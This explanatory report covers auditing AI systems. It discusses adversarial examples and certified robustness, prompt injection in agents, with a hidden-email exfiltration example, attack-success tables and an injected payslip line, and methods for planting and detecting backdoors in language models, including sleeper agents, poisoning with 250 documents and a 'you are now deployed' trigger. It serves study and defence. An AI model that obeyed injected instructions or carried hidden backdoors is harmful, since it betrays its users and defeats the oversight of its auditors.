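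Security engineers follow a principle from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and its users can replace it if it leaks. The bank's scoring rule fails this standard if it stops working once people read it. The bank cannot replace the rule as easily as a key, and it may not notice a leak.

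Keeping weights secret gives only partial protection. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Publishing the weights still helps attackers, who can then calculate gradients and fine-tune away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Publication also gives outside researchers the same freedom to examine the model, including those the developer would never have invited.

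Test questions are different because they work like a key. If an auditor publishes the 400 applications it will use, the bank can prepare answers to them, just as Meta prepared for the searches of Japanese regulators. The auditor can also replace the questions fairly easily after each audit. Kerckhoffs' principle therefore supports keeping test sets confidential as long as everything else about the test is public: what it measures, how the auditor draws the cases, how many there are and what counts as a failure. The auditor could publish a commitment to the questions before the audit and the questions themselves afterwards, so that others can check that nobody chose them to suit the result.

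A developer can keep a model secret from the public and still open it to auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors deep access without letting the weights leave the developer's servers. Auditors could write tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

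These arrangements need care because harmless-looking numbers can reveal the weights. In the loan model, an auditor who learns that an income of 50 contributed 25 points can calculate that the weight is 0.5. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to a request and someone else decides. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI decides on further access, although Transluce can take a disagreement to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

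When an auditor's access is confidential, everyone else must take its findings partly on trust. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, though the board committee will get the full version. Transluce has promised to publish which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so readers can at least tell a clean result from one the auditor could not check.

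## How well do AI systems resist manipulated inputs?

Image classifiers trained to withstand tampering still misread many pictures when an attacker changes the pixels slightly. AI agents that read emails and web pages became much harder to hijack during 2026, but attackers still sometimes succeed, and the published success rates depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. These attacks change what the software receives without changing the facts, unlike the gaming of credit scores, where applicants really did open the extra accounts.

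### The worst change within a budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. To measure how well a model resists, researchers set a budget for the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, f the model and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the budget. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, has two common definitions. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.5. The budget must be small enough that the correct answer stays the same, so a person looking at the altered X-ray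 would still see a pistol.

Tiny changes to many inputs can do damage because their effects add up. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other input by 0.01. Each change raises the score by only 0.001, but together they raise it by 10. If the changes were the same size but in random directions, most would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.1. A laboratory that tested this model with random noise would therefore underestimate the effect of an attack by a factor of about 100.

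The bank's small loan formula has only two inputs, so an applicant would have to declare an extra 20 thousand in income to gain 10 points, and a payslip would show that the claim was false. An X-ray image has 150,000 inputs, which nobody checks individually. Large networks are not linear, but *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Goodfellow and colleagues with showing that changes of this linear kind are enough to fool them.

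### Training on the worst cases

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst change to every example:

1. The computer takes a batch of training images.
2. For each image, it uses gradients to search for the most damaging change within the budget, usually in several small steps.
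3. It adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered images.
4. It repeats the process with the next batch, and the attacks adapt to the new weights.

With ten search steps, each adjustment takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one, so training costs roughly eleven times as much.

Researchers often test defences against manipulated inputs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the standard test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several defences on a mid-sized network. With one of them, a 2026 method called FTA2C, the network classified 86.36 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 60.44 per cent under the weakest attack in the comparison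 and 48.10 per cent under the strongest. Larger networks have scored higher, but CIFAR-10 is an easy test, with simple pictures and only ten possible answers.

The defence also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, an effect that *VanillaBench* (2026) sets out to measure. At an airport, this would affect the great majority of bags, which nobody has tampered with. The network learns to resist the changes it met in training, but a smuggler can also turn the bag on its side. That exceeds any ℓ∞ budget, which limits how much each pixel may change, because the rotation changes many pixels completely.

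### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a classifier's answer for a particular input. In 2024 the strongest method was randomised smoothing, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). It works with almost any classifier:

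1. The computer makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The noise in every colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The network classifies all the copies, and the most common answer becomes the official one.
3. If noisy copies get that answer with a probability of at least p, no change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the official answer.

The radius R is

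R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. If only 90 per cent of the copies agree, the radius shrinks to 0.64, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this guarantee and showed that it is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from σ and p alone. The worst case is a network that separates the two answers with a flat boundary. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image lies 2.326 standard deviations from that boundary, a distance of 1.16 when σ = 0.5. An attacker who pushes the image straight towards the boundary must move it that far to tie the vote.

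Nobody can try every possible noisy copy, so the computer estimates p from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is only 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all 10,000 copies in a larger sample agreed, the radius would rise only to 1.60. Classifying so many copies makes the method slow, which is its main weakness in practice.

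In Cohen and colleagues' best-known result, from 2019, their classifier gave the right answer for 49 per cent of photographs from ImageNet, a collection in 1,000 categories, and was certified to keep that answer under any change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. No other certified defence worked on ImageNet at the time. Researchers later certified larger radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) recounts, but several negative results point to an inherent trade-off with accuracy. Adding more noise increases σ in the formula but also makes the picture harder to recognise.

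A certified radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers, which software usually scales to between 0 and 1. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them moves each by 0.003, less than the 1/255 step between neighbouring colour values. Changing just two of the numbers from 0 to 1 makes a change of length 1.41, which the certificate does not cover. Attack tests on ImageNet commonly let every number change by up to 4/255, and the length of such a change can reach 6.1.

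The certificate also does not cover rotated bags, odd-shaped objects next to the pistol or anything else that changes many pixels a lot. It does not show that the answer is right, because a scanner can classify a pistol as a hairdryer with a large certified radius. It applies only to the voting procedure, so it no longer holds if the airport runs the network once per bag to save time. It has no obvious use for the loan formula, where D can only be 0 or 1, or for a language model, where adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a page.

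### Instructions and data in one sequence

A bank that uses a language model as an agent faces a different problem, prompt injection, because the agent reads text written by strangers and can also act. In a prompt injection, the system wrongly treats text placed in this material as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text requesting the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden text and may forward the messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

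Current language models are vulnerable to manipulated inputs because they receive all text as tokens in one sequence. Zhou and colleagues rank the text an agent reads by authority, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's request, then documents, web pages and the output of other software. They find "no enforcement point" between these levels. In database software, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so nothing the customer types as a name will run as a command. A language model has to infer from wording and context which passages are instructions, and it can get this wrong. If an applicant's payslip contains a line in white type stating that the bank has already checked his income, the loan agent may take that as a message from the bank.

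Developers can respond in the training, around the model, or in the design of the whole system.

A model can be trained to follow the system prompt and the user and to treat all other input as information. This needs no extra software and works in any application, but it only makes the model less likely to obey instructions hidden in that other input. Adversarial training also only reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, but for text there is the further problem that nobody has defined a limit on how much an attacker may change the input.

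Filters work outside the model. Anthropic runs probes that inspect what tools return before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. In Claude Code, a classifier also blocks potentially dangerous actions before they run. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and the misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, up to 10 per cent could get past both, so an auditor should test the layers together. Filters can also flag harmless content. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless document in 200 would hold up 500 of a bank's 100,000 applications a year.

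Restrictive designs accept that the model may be fooled and limit what follows. Zhou and colleagues list "capability-based" agent architectures among the published defences, in which ordinary code decides what each piece of data may be used for. For the loan agent, such a design could work like this:

1. One model sees only the bank's instructions and writes a plan: read the form, extract the income, fetch this applicant's credit report, apply the policy.
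2. A second model reads the applicant's documents. It has no tools and may return only a number for the income and a yes or no for each listed question.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and rejects every action that is not in it.

Hidden text in the payslip could still make the second model report an income of 90 thousand instead of 50. That is as bad as a forged payslip, and the bank can catch it the same way, by asking the employer. But however persuasive the text is and however often the applicant tries, it could not make the agent send out other customers' files, because no step of the plan allows it. This design makes the agent less flexible, since an agent that has to read a web page before deciding what to do next cannot write its whole plan in advance.

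### Success rates and the number of attempts

Most of the detailed public figures on prompt injection come from one company, Anthropic, and from tests that the security firm Gray Swan has run on Anthropic's models and those of its competitors. Gray Swan collects attacks in public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government institutes, the UK's AISI and the US CAISI, describe one of these competitions. The benchmark in Anthropic's September system card uses 1,804 of the collected attacks in 37 scenarios to test whether an agent can be made to leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

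The table draws on that card and on reports about earlier models from The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and VentureBeat. "Screen control" means the agent operates a graphical interface as a person would. The tests differ, so only the rows for the September benchmark are directly comparable.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate | With added safeguards | Reported by |
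|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% | 57.1% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, September benchmark | 1, 10, 15 | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% | | Anthropic |
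| Claude Fable 5.1, September benchmark | 1, 10, 15 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, September benchmark | 15 | 9.2% | | Anthropic |
| Most other companies' models, September benchmark | 15 | 24–53% | | Anthropic |

Success rates rise with the number of attempts. Against Opus 4.6 in screen control, a single attempt succeeded about one time in six, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded almost four times in five. An auditor cannot calculate the second figure from the first. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 63 per cent. Attacks evidently succeed early on some tasks and keep failing on others, and only further attempts can show how many tasks resist. Results from 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 therefore do not show how often 200 would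 succeed.

Safeguards also seem less effective against an attacker who keeps trying. They stopped about 70 per cent of the single attempts that would have worked against Opus 4.8 in coding, but reduced the success rate against Opus 4.6 in screen control by only 27 per cent after 200 attempts. The comparison is no more than suggestive because the models and tasks differ.

Resistance to manipulated inputs depends as much on the setting as on the model. For Fable 5.1, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent in screen control, 0.3 per cent in coding and zero in other tool use. Browsers were long the weakest point. VentureBeat reported that professional attackers testing the Opus 4.8 browser agent without safeguards hijacked it in about 31 per cent of cases. By July, according to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios.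 This was rapid progress on a problem that OpenAI had said in December 2025 might never be fully solved.

Fable 5.1's figure describes a service that uses more than one model. During the test, Anthropic's general blocking classifiers were switched on, but its defences specific to prompt injection were not. The classifiers passed the request to the older Opus 4.8 in 23 per cent of all runs and in about half of the coding runs. This did not distort the result much, since attackers succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in 4 of the other 5,471. But an auditor who had checked only the weights of Fable 5.1 would have been wrong about which model answered in almost a quarter of the runs. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November, so the September figure does not cover the newer version.

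### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Real attackers can study a defence for as long as they like, whereas a fixed list of attacks tests only whether the defence stops what people had already thought of. Some defences against adversarial examples can even pass such a test by accident, because they distort the gradient and attacks that follow it miss damaging changes that still exist. *Auto-ART* reports that even TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, has this flaw under some settings.

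Image researchers have repeatedly found that defences were weaker than first reported. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and applied it to more than 50 defended models. The models' published robustness was often more than 10 percentage points too high. Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a large re-evaluation from 2025, found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it tested, many of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

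Gray Swan's benchmark is not adaptive in this sense. According to Anthropic, models that were targets in the competitions do worse because participants tailored their attacks to them, so it reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but the 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 then measures how well attacks written for other models work on it. An attacker who spent a month on Fable 5.1 itself would probably do better.

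Some evidence shows how much the choice of attacks affects measured robustness. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 per cent for the same model, having added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The rate for Fable 5 rose from 2.8 to 6.5 per cent. Other test conditions may have changed too, but a model's attack success rate can evidently more than double within weeks without any change in its weights. In the coding rows, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 either because the newer model was weaker or because its attacker was stronger, and we cannot tell which from the two percentages.

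Researchers test defences less realistically than attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that studies test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks there. They also had two reviewers classify the same 30 studies, and the reviewers agreed least on whether a defence had faced an adaptive attack. An audit report should therefore state what the attackers knew, which parts of the system they could see, how long they had and whether they could observe how the filters responded, rather than just call the attack "adaptive".

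### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises Binance's own report. In June, an engineer who helped build Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several rounds of interviews with a company that did not exist and downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

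On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The transfers went on for almost four hours, partly because Binance had to build new procedures for revoking permissions during the theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

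Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the victim's AI was the only new element in the hack. The rest was a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he said "none of it required a model". Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews because his company sells software that detects suspicious behaviour in video calls, but the published sequence of events supports his account.

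The public accounts do not explain how the attackers used the tool. They may have injected instructions into something it read, or typed requests from an engineer's computer. In the second case, resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the requests came from an account that the tool was supposed to obey. Limits on what the tool could do would have helped in both cases. Binance's losses are therefore a better argument for restricting what a tool can do than for any particular success rate in resisting injection, and they suggest how much can depend on a single permission.

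### What an auditor could certify

Because Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no robustness figure, an auditor would have to choose one and defend it.

An auditor can establish a range for an image classifier's robustness. Accuracy under attack is the upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it, and certified accuracy is the lower limit, because no attack within the budget can push accuracy below it. If a luggage scanner keeps 65 per cent accuracy under the strongest available attack and has a certified accuracy of 45 per cent for the same ℓ2 budget, its true robustness for that budget is somewhere between the two. Both figures also have sampling error. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) bases its accuracy figures for robust ImageNet models on 1,000 photographs, and a sample of that size leaves a margin of 3 percentage points either way for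 a model that gets 60 per cent right. As the paper's title indicates, a model that passes such tests need not categorise pictures as people do, so a high score does not guarantee that the scanner will correctly classify bags that look unusual in other ways.

Agents have no equivalent of the lower limit. The auditor can report that a named version, with named safeguards, withstood a stated number of attempts by stated attackers, and can add a margin for chance. Finding no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate of up to 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios. Fable 5.1's total of five successful attacks in 7,124 runs is a rate of 0.07 per cent. At that rate, the email in Anthropic's example, sent to a thousand inboxes, would hijack 0.7 agents on average. This average is misleading because an email that fools one copy of a model will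 probably fool many others, so most such emails would fail everywhere and a few would succeed widely. Both calculations also assume that future attackers resemble the testers, which no sample can establish.

The strongest statement an auditor could sign today about the loan agent concerns which actions it is allowed to take. By reading a few thousand lines of ordinary code, the auditor can check that nothing in an applicant's documents can make the agent email anyone, open another customer's file or approve a loan above a set amount without a human signature. If the code is correct and the bank keeps running it, this holds however many times someone tries to manipulate the agent. The auditor would still need to measure and separately report the error rate for the number the agent reads off the payslip.

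## Can tampering with training data or weights be detected?

Restricting what an agent may do limits the damage from a bad model, but it does not show whether someone tampered with the model before the bank received it. Auditors can detect some tampering, mainly when they have the weights and a fixed phrase triggers the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft present a scanner that detected 36 of 41 language models that had the simplest kind of backdoor. But a 2022 proof shows that in some types of network, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical examination. Detection therefore depends largely on who tampered with the model and what they had access to.

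### Who could interfere, and why test scores stay the same

Many people could poison training data, because developers take much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Contractors who write examples for fine-tuning could include poisoned ones. A company that trains a model for a client, or uploads one for download, can change the weights directly, and so can an employee with access to the files.

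In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company builds in a backdoor and sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves them.

The bank would probably test the model on past applications before using it. Suppose it uses 10,000 of them, and one ordinary application in 10 million contains the trigger by chance. The test then has a 0.1 per cent chance of including the trigger, so the bank will almost certainly see the accuracy it expected. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for *ToxScreen*, a benchmark for detection methods, and these models kept their performance on ordinary tasks.

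Attackers can also tamper with the code that comes with the weights, so that loading a model file runs malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate and better understood problem, for which ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence. Those scanners can miss a poisoned model because it may contain no malicious code.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

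Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones. To test this, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

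The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that text would have required roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

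Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The planted behaviours were also simple, and frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights.

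Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) and Kaneko (2026) planted backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, so their experiments do not test the figure of 250 for models trained from scratch. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko proves that no such figure can hold for every trigger, because some trigger conditions are too hard for a model to learn from any practical number of examples.

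### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper contains two main results, which differ in what the examiner can see.

The first applies to any classifier and to an examiner who has only black-box access. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether an application contains a valid digital signature, hidden in details such as the last digits of the loan amount. When the signature is valid, the component overrules the rest of the model. Only someone with the private key can produce such a signature, so nobody else can find, in a practical amount of time, a single application on which the tampered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An examiner with the weights might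 still notice the signature check, because the trainer has not tried to disguise it.

In the second result, the examiner has the training data as well as white-box access, but still no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing whether the model has a backdoor. This result covers a much narrower class of models. The best-known is a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the doctored numbers from honest ones, an examiner would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to be the basis for encryption that is expected to withstand quantum computers.

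This second backdoor has a weakness that the first lacks. Anyone who sees one altered application beside the original can work out the change and use it on any other application. A customer of the "profile-cleaning" service could therefore start a rival service.

The theorem does not show that today's large networks contain such backdoors, or that anyone could hide one equally well in a language model. Training changes every layer of those networks many times, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoor could survive that. But they proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged. A bank therefore cannot rely on a little extra training to remove a backdoor.

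The theorem implies that if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient test can correctly decide from an arbitrary network's weights whether it is clean. It also weakens claims of robustness, because a dishonest trainer could supply a model that looks exactly like one trained to resist adversarial examples, even though every input can be slightly altered to fool it.

### Why poisoned data are harder to hide behind

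According to Kaneko's proof, an outside attacker who can only plant examples in the training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose the attacker labels 1,000 examples according to a secret rule, and a model trained on them reacts whenever the rule applies. The training procedure has then learned the rule, so a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the attacker to install.

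Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. When the secret rule was easy, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both became more successful as the number of examples rose, but when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither rose above chance.

This result does not contradict the 2022 theorem, which concerns a dishonest trainer who tampers with the random numbers or the weights, not with labels. It is also of limited help to the bank, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger and a bank that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get them from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after an attack. The result is therefore more useful for stopping a second attack than for preventing the first.

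### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

A simplified version of the method works on the bank's loan formula. Suppose an applicant earns 50 thousand and has a D of 1. Instead of submitting his application, the bank splits it at random into two, perhaps one with an income of 37 and a D of 0 and one with an income of 13 and a D of 1. The model gives them 18.5 and −13.5 points, which add up to 5, the same score the formula gives the whole application. The model never receives the application that the attacker prepared. If the backdoor affects 1 per cent of ordinary-looking applications, a random split gives a wrong total at most 2 per cent of the time. The bank can make five independent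 splits and take the middle result, which will be wrong at most about once in 13,000 cases.

The method works because the correct scores follow a simple formula. The 2024 paper proves that versions of it work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The model must also be accurate on average. The defender needs only black-box access and need not trust the model's supplier, because it is the correct answers, not the model, that must have one of these forms. But the defender must know that they do. Nobody has shown this for good replies to a customer's letter, so the proofs do not cover language models.

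Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among noisy copies of an input, resembles the random splits but gives weaker protection. The noisy copies all lie close to the original, so an attacker who expects the method can corrupt the whole region around that input. The random splits spread the questions over the full range of ordinary applications, and the attacker must leave most of these alone to keep the model accurate.

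Removing backdoors from language models is still experimental. In an Anthropic study of "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a more specialised form of adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations, has since improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Even then, a defender cannot be certain that no backdoor remains.

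### How well detectors work

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme on backdoors in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), compares two approaches. Weight analysis quickly checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It works best on small models when the examiner has clean ones for comparison, and is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes far more computing because there are so many possible triggers. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 five-token phrases.

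Microsoft's scanner avoids most of that search by getting the model to give the trigger away:

1. It makes the model generate text under 510 different sampling settings, from a starting point that tends to bring out memorised training data. Backdoored models often repeat their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary questions and looks for signs of a backdoor, such as the model suddenly becoming very sure of its next words.
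4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's answers.

The 36 successes out of 41 came from models that gave one fixed reply to the trigger. The scanner also found 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with a rival method, ICLScan, on 36 fixed-reply models. Their scanner found 31 of them, while ICLScan found 13, even though they had told it the exact behaviour to look for. They developed one of the two methods and built most of the test models, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

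The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about half the time. Even that false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 downloadable models had a fixed-reply backdoor, the scanner would find about 9 of them, but at a 5 per cent rate it would also flag about 50 clean ones. Only about one flagged model in seven would have a backdoor. However, the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger, which a person can test in a few minutes.

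Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The last step only partly meets this assumption. It uses one measure for fixed replies and counts security flaws for code, but a defender who had not thought of insecure code would not have chosen to count them. The largest model they tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss some other types of backdoor, and that it needs the model files, so it cannot check a model available only through an API.

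Its most important assumption is that the trigger is a fixed string, but a trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a fact, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, searched for triggers of this kind in models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A detector may give an auditor a useful lead even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor triggered by a code word about deployment. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw them would know which subject to investigate.

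Other researchers try to detect a backdoor when it is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones in sleeper-agent models with an AUROC above 99 per cent. Given one random prompt of each kind, such a probe would score the triggered one as more suspicious more than 99 times in 100. Some of these probes worked without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the triggers. They also found that the internal features that recognise a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor. Some of the evidence is very thin. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses 40 responses from a single model with a known trigger, and only 20 of them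 are clean. Even with no false alarms on those 20, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

A detector may also correctly flag a trojan that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these just like planted ones. The bank would want to know about either kind, but an alarm alone is weak evidence that the model's supplier acted dishonestly.

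### Recording how the model was made

Because examining a finished model leaves so much doubt, Reese and colleagues recommend combining it with careful sourcing of data and checks on a model's provenance, meaning the record of where it came from and how its makers produced it. The bank could ask its supplier for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
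| Hashes of the training files | Changes made after hashing | Poisoned documents already in the files |
| Software bill of materials, a list of components and their versions | A component with a known flaw, or an unexpected base model | Unknown flaws and unlisted components |
| Signature on the finished weights | Changes made after signing | Anything the signer did earlier |
| Repeated training run | Departures from the recorded data and method | Poisoned data, doctored random numbers |
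| Cryptographic proof of training | The same departures, without showing the auditor the data | The same problems |

Checking a model's digital signature would reveal that someone had replaced the model on a download site, but a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

Reproducible training is a stronger check, in which the auditor repeats the run with the recorded data, code, settings and random seed, then compares the hash of the resulting weights with the supplier's. This takes about as much computation as the original training, and the hashes will match only if both runs add their numbers in the same order. A match does not rule out the white-box backdoor of 2022, because its trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and manipulates only the random numbers. The auditor therefore has to supply those numbers, or several parties have to generate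 them together, just as a fair visa lottery needs a starting value that no official could choose.

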